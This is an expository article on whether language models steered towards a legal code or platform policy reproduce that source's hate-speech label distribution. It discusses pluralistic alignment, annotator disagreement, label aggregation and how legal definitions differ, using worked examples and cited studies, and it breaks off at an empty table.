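# Do Steered Language Models Reproduce the Label Distribution of Their Feedback Source?

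## What does it mean for a steered model to reproduce a label distribution?

Given a text, a large language model computes a probability for each possible next word. This lets developers use it as a classifier by showing it a forum post, asking whether the post is hate speech, and reading the answer as a label. But people disagree about what hate speech is, and laws and platform rules define it differently. Developers have therefore looked for ways to steer a model towards one source's view during use, without retraining it. The question is whether the steered model gives each label as often as the source would, and to the same posts.

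Section 318 of the Canadian Criminal Code makes it an offence to advocate genocide, meaning acts such as killing committed with intent to destroy an identifiable group. YouTube's hateful conduct policy covers much more speech. The December 2022 version, which Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) collected in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, protects veterans, among other groups, while section 318 does not list them. A post comparing veterans to vermin could therefore break YouTube's policy but would fall outside section 318. Suppose that, given the same 100 posts, lawyers applying section 318 would flag 2 and moderators applying YouTube's policy would flag 15 (both numbers are invented). A model steered towards section 318 should then answer Yes for about 2 of the posts, and the same model steered towards YouTube's policy should answer Yes for about 15.

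Such gaps occur in real data. Luo and colleagues recruited law students to label 488 posts from existing datasets against eleven definitions, including the Criminal Code and YouTube's policy. At least three students read each post, and the majority decided its label. They found 22 violations (4.5%). Twenty of the posts came from a dataset called Implicit Hate Speech, where 9 of them were labeled hateful, but the law students labeled none of them that way. One of the posts asked how anybody could lend money to someone who could be deported, which the researchers regard as discrimination but not legally hate speech.

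### The basic terms

A label is one of a fixed set of answers that a person or a model can give to an item, here Yes, No or Unsure. A label distribution is the share of each answer, either among the annotators of a single item (the item-level distribution) or across a set of items. A label's share across a set of items is its overall label rate.

The feedback source is the person, group or written rule whose judgement the model is supposed to follow. A written rule has no label distribution until somebody applies it, so for a criminal code the reference distribution is that of the labels legally trained annotators gave with the code in front of them.

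Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) distinguish two forms of feedback in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*. Coarse feedback is a general guideline for every item, and their example is "detect harmful statements". The text of section 318, placed above each post, is also coarse feedback. Granular feedback is a comment on a single item, such as "this is targeting a population of people". It is more concrete but usually costs more, because an expert has to write it for each post.

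Developers can steer at several points between the input and the answer:

- To steer by prompt, the developer writes the feedback into the input, for instance a policy, then the post, then a question that asks for Yes, No or Unsure. Nothing inside the model changes.
- To steer by decoding, the developer changes the rule that turns the model's probabilities into an answer. In the version that Luo, Dahan and Zhu call pluralistic decoding, the model runs once with each source's feedback, and the rule amplifies what each piece of feedback changed and combines the results.
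- To steer by activations, the developer adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. One way to find the direction is to run the model on the same items with and without the feedback and average the difference.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a steered model reproduces the label distribution of its source could mean that the overall label rates agree, so that if the source flags 5% of the posts, the model does too. It could also mean that the model and the source give each post the same label. Or it could mean that the model's uncertainty about each post matches how the annotators are divided, so that if one annotator in three says Yes, the model gives Yes a probability of about a third.

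An invented example shows how far apart these are. Three annotators apply one definition to four posts, and we compare three models with them.

| Post | Annotators answering Yes | Majority label | Model X, answer | Model Y, probability of Yes | Model Z, probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | Yes | No | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2 of 3 | Yes | No | 100% | 67% |
| C | 1 of 3 | No | Yes | 0% | 33% |
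| D | 0 of 3 | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The majority labels flag half the posts, and model X flags the other half. The overall label rates match exactly, even though model X is wrong about every post. A bar chart of the two rates would not show these errors.

Model Y gives the majority label on all four posts, so its overall rate must also match the rate among the majority labels. But it doesn't reproduce the annotators' disagreement. It gives its label for post B with as much confidence as for post A, although one of the three annotators disagreed about B. Only model Z matches the label distribution for each post.

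Model Z also agrees with the majority on every post if we always take its more probable label. If we instead draw a label at random according to its probabilities, we will get No for post B one time in three.

The overall rate similarly depends on whether we count majority labels or pooled votes. In the table, both happen to give 50% Yes. If each of ten posts had instead received one Yes vote out of three, the majority labels would give a rate of 0% and the pooled votes a rate of 33%, so no model could match both.

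When Yes is rare, a high percentage of matching answers also doesn't show that a model flags the right posts. Suppose the posts that the law students found unclear count as not flagged. In the set of 488 posts with 22 violations, a model could flag 22 different posts. It would reproduce the 4.5% exactly and agree with the law students on 444 of the 488 posts (91%), but find none of the violations.

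### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Much of the vocabulary for these comparisons comes from work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to build AI systems that represent differing human values instead of an average of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked whether a borderline post is hate speech, such a model would give the arguments for and against.

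A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and gives an answer that is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer at the same rate as a stated population. If 30% of the population would call a post hate speech, the model labels it hate speech 30% of the time.

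Overton pluralism has little bearing on one-word labels because, as Sorensen and colleagues note, it needs long answers with room for several views. The label Unsure doesn't meet that need, since it is a third label and doesn't state the other two. The other two kinds of pluralism do apply, and they are easy to confuse.

Distributional alignment, the measurable side of distributional pluralism, is how closely a model's label distribution matches that of a stated human reference. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, writes P(y | x) for the share of people who give answer y to question x and Q(y | x) for the model's probability of that answer, and aims to minimize the distance between Q and P. In one of Jo's examples, an American survey asked how much priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. In response, 53.8%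 of respondents said a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% that it should not be done. A model that always answers "a top priority" picks the most popular answer but is poorly aligned in this sense, because it gives no probability to the answers that about 46% of respondents chose.

Suppose a model is asked whether the insult to veterans is hate speech. Under section 318 the answer is No, and a model that follows the section should say No with near certainty, however often it is asked. Among the general public, perhaps 40% would call the post hate speech (again an invented figure), so a model aligned with the public should say Yes 40% of the time. A model cannot do both in reply to the same prompt, because each Yes that helps it match the public would be an error under section 318. Sorensen and colleagues make this point more generally about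 moral dilemmas, where a particular ethical framework may allow only one answer even though a population may disagree. They also warn that the randomness in distributional pluralism is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Enforcing a statute seems to be such a case.

The two targets are the same when the source is itself a population. A model steered towards a country should reproduce that country's spread of opinion, so its distribution should be narrow if the country is nearly unanimous.

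Written rules fall in between, because lawyers who apply the same section to the same post can disagree. The target can then be either the spread of their judgments or a single verdict. Luo and colleagues chose the verdict in their 2023 dataset, taking a majority vote of at least three annotators to simulate a court's decision. A model that matches that reference should be certain where the court would convict, even if one of the three annotators would have acquitted. "The label distribution of the criminal code" is therefore undefined unless one says which target is meant.

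### How researchers use the terms now

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the most recent survey to try to organize the terms, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) classify each work by its objective and its human reference. The objective is one of the three kinds of pluralism. The human reference is the group of people whose judgements define success: an aggregate population, a country or region, or a demographic subgroup. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both an objective and a reference grounded in human data. Some of the 29 fit more than one combination of objective and reference, so there are 38 placements in all.

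| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

These counts come from a single round of coding without a second coder, and Wu and Bodhwani do not offer them as a census of the field. The table has no column for a written rule, which matters more for the present question than the counts do. Wu and Bodhwani exclude values, roles and personas from the table unless a paper also measures an actual population. Where a model follows a role or a value, they ask for evidence suited to that condition. For a legal definition, that evidence would naturally be labels from people competent to apply it.

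Wu and Bodhwani also found that a paper's name for its goal can be misleading. In a 2026 preprint, Yang, Wenger and So present their framework as a measure of distributional pluralism, but it measures whether a model's outputs cover the range of human answers, not how often each answer occurs. Wu and Bodhwani therefore classify it as Overton pluralism and mark the decision as borderline.

Some definitions also blur the distinction between steerable and distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines distributional pluralism as the result when developers "steer models" towards a population's distribution. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines steerable pluralism only in terms of "explicit user attributes", which would exclude steering towards a criminal code. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) has a wider definition that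 includes an organisation's policy, but it requires the model to genuinely adopt the policy and not just imitate its outputs, so even perfect agreement post by post would not be enough. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) separates the concepts more clearly. It treats steerability from examples or instructions in the prompt, coverage of the possible outputs, and distributional alignment as related goals that need separate measurement.

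Wu and Bodhwani's most useful distinction for steering is between movement, which is any change in the model's answers, and fidelity, which is change toward the source's labels. Measuring fidelity requires the source's own labels. They propose taking the unsteered model's distance from the source and subtracting the steered model's distance. Suppose the unsteered model flags 40% of posts and the lawyers flag 5%. If steering brings the model down to 25%, the gap shrinks from 35 points to 20, and the result is +15. If steering raises it to 70%, the model has moved twice as far, but the gap grows to 65 points and the result is −30. Even the +15 shows only an improvement, since the model still flags five times as many posts as the lawyers do.

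Averages can hide errors across groups of people, just as they can across posts. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two rates correctly predicts 50% overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

The survey's table lists the 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues once, under distributional pluralism by country, for its test on opinion polls from different countries. Wu and Bodhwani leave out its steering towards legal and platform definitions because they do not count the labels of those perspectives as measured human targets. Yet Luo and colleagues report "some alignment to the label distribution" of the coarse feedback for these definitions. They had expected the model to answer Yes least often when steered towards the criminal code. That claim concerns only the order of the overall label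 rates. A model that flagged 60% of posts under a platform's policy and 50% under the code would satisfy it, even if moderators and lawyers would have flagged 15% and 2%.

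## Why do annotators disagree, and how is their disagreement recorded?

To check whether a steered model labels posts as its source would, researchers need a record of how people label the same posts, and those people often disagree. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the workers were not unanimous on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

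Whether a faithful model should reproduce a split vote depends on why the annotators disagreed. If one of the three clicked the wrong button, the model should ignore that vote. If they hold different views about hate speech, a model of their views should reproduce the split.

### Causes of disagreement

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, survey the reasons why people disagree about toxic comments. Six causes matter here, each with an invented post:

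- A slip: an annotator means to mark "Happy birthday, Grandma!" as normal and clicks the wrong button.
- Ambiguous text: "Lovely, another family from abroad on our street" is a welcome if the writer is sincere and an insult if the writer is sarcastic.
- Missing context: "They should all go home" could be about football fans after a match or about refugees, and an annotator who sees only this post has to guess.
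- Different thresholds: two annotators agree that "Women can't drive" demeans women, but one thinks that is enough for hate speech and the other calls it merely offensive.
- Different values or experience: one annotator reads "Schools should ban headscarves" as an attack on Muslims, and another reads it as an opinion about schools.
- An unclear guideline: the rules forbid attacks on "protected groups" without listing any, so annotators have to decide for themselves whether "Veterans are vermin" breaks them.

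Zhang and colleagues call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. Slips and missing context cause reducible disagreement, and differences in values cause the irreducible kind. Disagreement caused by an unclear guideline is harder to classify. The guideline's author can clarify it by listing protected groups, for example, but must then decide whether to include veterans, and people with different values will decide differently.

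The votes don't show why annotators cast them, so a mistaken Yes looks the same as a sincere one. For example, some annotators save time by marking any comment with a curse word as toxic, while others find such words toxic in any context, and both groups produce the same labels.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, had 170 annotators rate posts on a detailed questionnaire and found that their judgements varied with age and personality. But the survey used only one hateful and one neutral post, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement in a large dataset comes from such traits.

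### Inferring the cause from the labels

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to find the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators, because explanations take time and people often misreport how they reached a decision. They distinguish operational failures (the annotator misunderstood or mishandled the task), policy ambiguity (the rule allows several readings) and value pluralism (annotators hold different views of harm). Operational failures call for better training, policy ambiguity for clearer wording, and value pluralism for a discussion about whose views should count.

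Their method starts from a list of concepts that bear on safety, such as ammunition (483 concepts for one dataset). Software marks which concepts occur in each text. For each annotator, the researchers then fit a small model that predicts the annotator's "safe" and "unsafe" labels from these marks. In one version, the model is a set of rules such as "the user states a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject", and a text counts as unsafe if any rule applies. To compare two annotators, the researchers list the rules that appear in only one annotator's model.

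They first tested this on annotators whose policies they knew. They told GPT-4o, a language model, to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and then as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The rules unique to Alice all concerned drugs and those unique to Bob all concerned weapons, as the assigned policies imply. The small models predicted individual labels less well. Their accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across two datasets and five language models acting as annotators, although the abstract reports it as above 80%.

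Oesterling and colleagues then studied human annotators using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some had rules based on harmful statements by the user. The researchers classify this as an operational failure. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the researchers classify as policy ambiguity because the instructions didn't settle the matter. The researchers also compared age groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers interpret this difference as value pluralism.

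A chatbot that changes the subject appears once as a case of ambiguity and once as a case of differing values. The researchers decide what caused each pattern that the method finds in the labels. An annotator who reacts to the user's words may have misread the task, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't stay friendly in such a conversation. Random slips leave no pattern, so they end up among the labels that the small model fails to predict. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is blurry, and that their models show "which annotators disagree on what, but not why". Knowing who disagrees on what is still useful for quality control, since a developer can see which instruction to check first.

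### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Researchers can rule out some of these causes in advance by how they instruct annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own view as they would in an opinion survey, from prescriptive annotation, in which they set that view aside and apply one rule, as a platform's moderators are asked to do.

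Under descriptive annotation, a split vote may be what the researcher wanted to find. It can also come from a mistake, which is hard to detect without a correct answer to compare with. Low agreement therefore shows that a task is subjective, but not that the labels are bad. Under prescriptive annotation, a split means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule doesn't cover the case, so the researcher should correct the label or rewrite the guideline.

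To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and randomly assigned 60 new annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labeled all 200 tweets. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt the post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a one-sentence definition, which called a post hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or members of that group because they belonged to it.

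| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines nearly eliminated disagreement, even on tweets chosen because people had disagreed about them. The short definition had no measurable effect. The control group disagreed about much the same tweets as the descriptive group, which suggests that the control annotators were following their own views.

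This is a problem for coarse feedback. If researchers steer a model with a one-sentence definition and compare it with people who read the same sentence, the reference may mostly reflect those people's opinions. An earlier experiment that Sang and Stanton cite suggests the same. Annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved partly towards it, but their agreement remained low (0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale). Real policies can be far more detailed. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

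Descriptive annotation has a different weakness: it needs many people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of views on one post takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators, but most datasets have three to five per post. Suppose 30% of a population would call a post hateful. Three people drawn at random will all say No about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%). When that happens, the post will look uncontroversial, and a model that gave the correct 30% would seem wrong.

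Many datasets, seemingly including HateXplain, follow neither approach consistently. Mathew and colleagues gave annotators a definition and examples for each label. They also ran a pilot with 621 people and kept the 253 who could classify posts accurately, which presupposes correct answers. But they did not have experts resolve the remaining disagreements, which could therefore reflect differences of opinion or errors.

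### Five votes and five ways to store them

Suppose five annotators label one post. Ana, Ben and Cleo say it is hate speech, and Dan and Eve say it isn't. A dataset or a model can represent this disagreement in several ways.

| Way of storing | What it holds for this post | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Yes | The two No votes |
| Soft label | 60% Yes, 40% No | Who voted which way, and how many people voted |
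| One label set per annotator | Ana Yes, Ben Yes, Cleo Yes, Dan No, Eve No | The reasons for the votes |
| One model output per annotator | Predicted: Ana Yes, Ben Yes, Cleo Yes, Dan No, Eve Yes | The actual votes, which predictions replace (Eve's is wrong) |
| Positive if anyone says so | Yes | How many people said Yes |

The majority label records a three-to-two vote the same way as a unanimous one. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that it can also make a dataset inconsistent. If two posts contain the same insult but different annotators read them, the majority may label one post hateful and not the other. A model trained on these labels then has to learn a difference that comes only from which annotators read which post.

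A soft label records how the votes split but not who cast them. If Dan and Eve always cast the No votes, they may share a standard that the others don't. If different people vote No each time, the disagreement is more likely to come from slips or difficult texts. The soft labels could be identical in both cases.

The third way, keeping a separate label set for each annotator, preserves this information and lets researchers compute the majority, soft and "anyone" labels. These sets have gaps because most annotators see only some of the posts. They also don't show which part of a guideline each annotator relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording that along with the label.

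Davani and colleagues predict the missing votes. Their model processes each post in a shared network with a separate output for each annotator, trained only on the posts that annotator labeled. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's vote and takes the majority. In one of their datasets, 18 annotators labeled 27,665 posts from Gab, with about three votes per post and 4,807 posts per annotator on average. The model can therefore estimate all 18 votes for a post that has only about three. Across seven tasks, it matched or beat a model trained on majority labels, and the spread of its predicted votes tracked the real disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. Taking the majority still hides this spread unless the developer reports it separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) presents a variant that uses less computation by grouping annotators who tend to agree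 and modeling each group instead of each person.

The rule "positive if anyone says so" suits a developer who would rather flag too much than miss a harmful post. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a similar approach, adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority so that a text counts as unsafe if any group objects. But one annotator's mistake is enough to flag a post, and adding annotators can only increase the number of flagged posts.

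Majority labels and pooled votes give different overall label rates, and the "anyone" rule widens the range. If five annotators each independently flag 10% of posts, the rate is 0.9% under majority labels, 10% under pooled votes and 41% under the "anyone" rule. Real annotators agree more often than this, which brings the three rates closer together. But a model that flags 10% of posts could still look far too strict, exactly right or far too lenient, depending on how the researchers recorded the same votes.

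### The boundary between hate and offence

Muhumuza and colleagues examined where annotators disagree in HateXplain and whether keeping more of their votes helps a model handle the disagreement. In the test set, annotators split on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), they split only between hate speech and offensive. The researchers call these boundary cases and regard them as the main concentration of disagreement.

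Disagreement is modestly concentrated at the boundary between hate speech and offensive. Each of the 950 posts has two votes for one label and one for another, because Mathew and colleagues set aside the 919 posts in the full dataset that received three different labels. On 672 of the 950, the majority chose hate speech or offensive. If the third annotator had picked either of the other two labels with equal chance, we would expect 336 boundary cases, or 35% of all splits. The actual share is only seven points higher. The other 545 splits included at least one vote for normal, so most splits were about whether the post was harmful at all. The paper also supports its claim with a chi-square test, but this test compares how often annotators split on posts with different majority labels (68% for offensive, 51% for hate speech, 36% for normal), not the share of boundary cases.

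The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that developers often use for classification. Model A learned from majority labels and model B from soft labels. Model C had a separate output for each of 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities from these outputs. They scored all three against the majority label.

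| | A: majority labels | B: soft labels | C: per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, boundary cases | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, split posts with majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

None of the methods raises accuracy to the level that the models reach on unanimous posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't solve the problem and that researchers should change how they collect labels, for instance by replacing the three categories with a 1-to-5 harm scale.

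However, the drop in accuracy is partly a result of the test. If the population is evenly divided between calling a post hate speech and calling it offensive, the majority among three annotators depends on who happened to get the post, and no model can predict it more than half the time. One of the three annotators dissented on each split post, so even the original annotators match the majority label only 67% of the time on these posts. Models A and B, at 58%, are only nine points below that.

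Accuracy against the majority label is also the wrong measure for model B, which learned to predict proportions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored models on HateXplain for both accuracy and how closely their predicted proportions matched the annotators'. In one design, training with soft labels lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.6% to 68.7%, but improved the match in proportions (Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.180 to 0.118, where 0 is a perfect match). In another design, soft labels did not improve the match. Model B might therefore have matched the annotators' disagreement better than model A without any change in its accuracy.

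Model C is a weaker test of per-annotator outputs than it seems. Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the averaging of probabilities to Davani and colleagues, who took a majority vote of the predictions instead. Model C's outputs also had far less data to learn from, since some annotators had labeled only about 50 posts. Its performance did not get worse on every kind of split. The published figures imply that when annotators disagreed but most chose "normal", model C was right about 71% of the time and model A about 57%. Model C seems to have largely stopped predicting "offensive", so its errors moved from one label to another.

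The clearest improvement is that the model's confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.710 to 0.495, because a moderator could send low-confidence posts to a human. But averaging 106 outputs that disagree will lower confidence by itself. To show that low confidence predicts errors, we would also need the model's confidence on right answers.

### Are different thresholds the cause?

Muhumuza and colleagues infer that annotators split on boundary cases because they draw the line between offence and hate in different places. Their main evidence against simple misreading is the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. They measured the overlap for each pair of annotators by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least one half, and some highlighted exactly the same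 words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.586) as for pairs who agreed (0.568). The researchers take this to mean that annotators saw the same evidence and judged it differently.

The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights undermines this argument. They asked for highlights after the majority vote, and only on posts that the majority had called hateful or offensive. Annotators had to highlight words that could justify "the final class", so someone who had voted offensive may have been marking the words that made the post hate speech. Some highlights came from new annotators because the researchers couldn't always get the original ones back. We would expect a large overlap if everybody was justifying the same label.

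Even if each annotator had highlighted the words behind their own label, there could be other explanations for their disagreement. Two people who skim for slurs will highlight the same slur, however carelessly they read the rest. They could also choose different labels based on the same words because a definition is unclear.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also offers some evidence of inconsistent labeling. Two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a model had contradicted the majority label, and they judged 335 of the labels problematic. In their view, some posts labeled "normal" insulted people for their identity, and the labels separated offensive posts from hateful ones inconsistently. But the researchers reviewed only posts where the model disagreed with the label, and they may simply have had a different threshold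 from the crowd workers.

Where the splits occur can't show whether annotators have different thresholds or misjudge severity, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels. Annotators who shared one threshold but sometimes misjudged how severe a post was would also split most often on posts near that threshold. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three annotators per post they can't separate real differences in threshold from noise.

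The individual votes would allow a better test. If annotators have different thresholds, some should consistently choose "hate speech" on boundary cases and others "offensive". If slips cause the disagreement, the rates at which annotators choose each label should differ no more than expected from chance and the mix of posts they received. HateXplain identifies who gave each vote, so researchers could check this without collecting new labels, though an annotator who consistently chose "hate speech" might be reading the definition differently rather than applying a different threshold.

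## How much do different definitions of hate speech change the labels?

HateXplain's definition of hate speech is loose enough for annotators to interpret it in very different ways. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen et al., 2022) compares the definitions behind 20 English datasets. HateXplain's definition names the groups that a post can target, but it doesn't specify how the post must refer to them or what harm it must risk causing. Two annotators could agree that a post insults refugees and still disagree about whether the insult makes it hate speech.

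### The parts of a definition

Khurana and colleagues, who draw on law and social science as well as computational linguistics, break a definition down into five choices:

- Target groups: Belgian law treats language as the basis of a group and Dutch law doesn't, so an attack on French speakers could be hate speech in Belgium only.
- Dominance: a definition can treat attacks on a society's dominant group like any others, ignore them, or count only the severe ones, such as calls for violence.
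- Speaker: a definition can make exceptions for people who reclaim a slur against their own group, or for artists and politicians, to whom Dutch law gives more freedom.
- Reference to the group: something in the text must connect the abuse to the group, such as a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is a threat, but it becomes hate speech only if the writer adds, for instance, a slur against the person's religion.
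- Consequence: most definitions cover incitement to violence or hatred, and some add incitement to discrimination or plain insults.

Of the 20 definitions, 18 name target groups and 13 name a consequence, but only six specify the kind of reference and none mentions the speaker. Intent is not one of the five choices, although some criminal laws, including section 318, require it.

Khurana and colleagues turned Dutch criminal law into a series of questions for annotators to show how the parts of a definition work together. Annotators first decide whether the target belongs to a listed group (race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, sexuality, disability), then whether the text refers to that group explicitly. Next, they decide whether the text incites violence, hatred or discrimination, or only insults the group. If it only insults the group, they also check whether the insult is based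 on gender, because Dutch law doesn't count those insults. Under these rules, "Catholics are stupid" is hate speech but "Women are stupid" isn't.

Annotators can still disagree about degree. As Khurana and colleagues point out, "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence. With separate questions, researchers can at least see where annotators disagree. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier German dataset whose annotators judged the target group, the conduct and whether the post was punishable. Agreement on the group and the conduct was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.52 and 0.70 (like Fleiss' kappa, but for two annotators). Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.43 for whether the post was punishable. One likely reason is that a punishable post needs both a protected group and a prohibited act, so a disagreement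 about either can change the verdict.

### One post under three definitions

We can apply three definitions that Luo and colleagues recorded for their 2023 dataset (section 318, Saskatchewan's human rights code and YouTube's policy) to an invented post: "People on welfare are lazy, and nobody should hire them."

Under section 318 the answer is No, because people on welfare are not among the identifiable groups, and refusing to hire people is neither killing them nor imposing living conditions calculated to destroy them physically. The writer would also have to intend to provoke somebody into genocide.

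Saskatchewan's code does protect people who receive public assistance. Luo and colleagues chose human rights codes that deal with hatred or contempt, so the post could violate the code if an annotator finds it contemptuous enough. YouTube's policy doesn't list people on welfare as a protected group, so the post doesn't break it.

The answers change if we put other groups in the same sentence. In the table, we assume that calling a group lazy and unfit to hire violates both the code and the policy.

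| Group in the post | Section 318 | Saskatchewan's code | YouTube's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immigrants | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Veterans | No | No | Yes |
| People on welfare | No | Yes | No |

The code's answer for immigrants is unclear because it lists nationality and ancestry but not immigration status.

The three definitions can't be ranked from strict to broad so that each one flags everything the stricter ones do. Section 318 is the strictest, but the code and YouTube's policy each flag a post that the other misses. If a dataset had ten such posts about veterans and ten about people on welfare, each of these two definitions would flag the ten posts that the other didn't. A model that followed the code when its developer had asked for YouTube's policy would then have the right overall label rate but the wrong label on every post.

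### How law students applied eleven definitions

To build their 2023 dataset, Luo and colleagues collected definitions from three families, with very different consequences for the person who posts.

| Family | Definitions | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Criminal Code | Section 318 (advocating genocide), section 319 (public incitement of hatred) | Criminal charges, with up to five years in prison under section 318 |
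| Human rights codes | Alberta, British Columbia, Saskatchewan, Northwest Territories | Compensation for the victim |
| Platform policies | Meta, Reddit, TikTok, Twitter, YouTube | Removal of the post, or suspension of the account |

Ten law students labeled the posts under a law professor's supervision. They had a document with the definitions and relevant examples or case law. For each post, a student first chose Violates, Does not violate or Unclear. Unclear was for posts with hateful or violent language whose meaning depended on missing context. A student who chose Violates then ticked the definitions the post violated, and could also explain the choice or highlight the words that decided it.

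The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The students' alpha was 0.623, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they disagreed about 38% as often as chance would predict. Their labels can still match on a high percentage of posts when most posts are clearly harmless. For example, if 90% of all labels are No and 10% are Yes, two labels picked at random would differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An alpha of 0.623 would then mean that two students differed on just under 7% of posts.

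Luo and colleagues call this relatively high agreement. The figure comes from the first round of annotation, and an early version of the paper reports it for only five students, so it probably describes those five rather than all ten.

### What the first round found

In the first round, the students marked 22 of the 488 posts (4.5%) as violations and 28 (5.7%) as Unclear. Counting the unclear posts as violations would raise the violation rate to 10.2%.

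Seventy of the posts came from four social media datasets: HateXplain, Implicit Hate Speech, SBIC and CounterContext. The researchers could compare the new labels for these posts with earlier ones.

| Source dataset | Posts | Hateful in the source dataset | Violations according to the law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| SBIC | 20 | 9 | 2 |
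| CounterContext | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 33 | 12 |

The number of hateful posts falls by almost two thirds, but the legal definitions are not narrower in every dataset. In HateXplain, the law students found more hate speech than the crowd workers had. This is possible because a post counts as a violation if it meets any of the eleven definitions, including the broad platform policies.

The annotators changed along with the definitions, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 33 to 12 to the definitions. Law students may read a post more cautiously than crowd workers, even with the same definition. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning annotators to different instructions. Another difficulty is that SBIC has no direct labels for hate speech, so Luo and colleagues counted its posts as hateful if they contained offensive language that targeted a group.

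The overall rate also depends on where the posts came from. The other 418 posts were news-site comments from the CivilComments dataset, and the students found violations in only ten of them (2.4%). Luo and colleagues had selected comments with a toxicity score above 0.5, so the rate among ordinary comments could be even lower. If they had taken every post from HateXplain, the overall rate might have been near 50%.

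### Why the final rate is partly a design choice

Twenty-two violations are hardly enough to train a model or measure its errors precisely, so Luo and colleagues asked the students to create more. They selected 80 posts that had either a minority of votes for Violates or at least one vote for Unclear. The students edited these posts to break a definition, or wrote new ones when they weren't sure how to edit them. This added 83 violations to the early version of the dataset. The final version has more added posts and also includes easy negatives, which are posts that clearly don't violate any definition.

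| Version of the dataset | Posts | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
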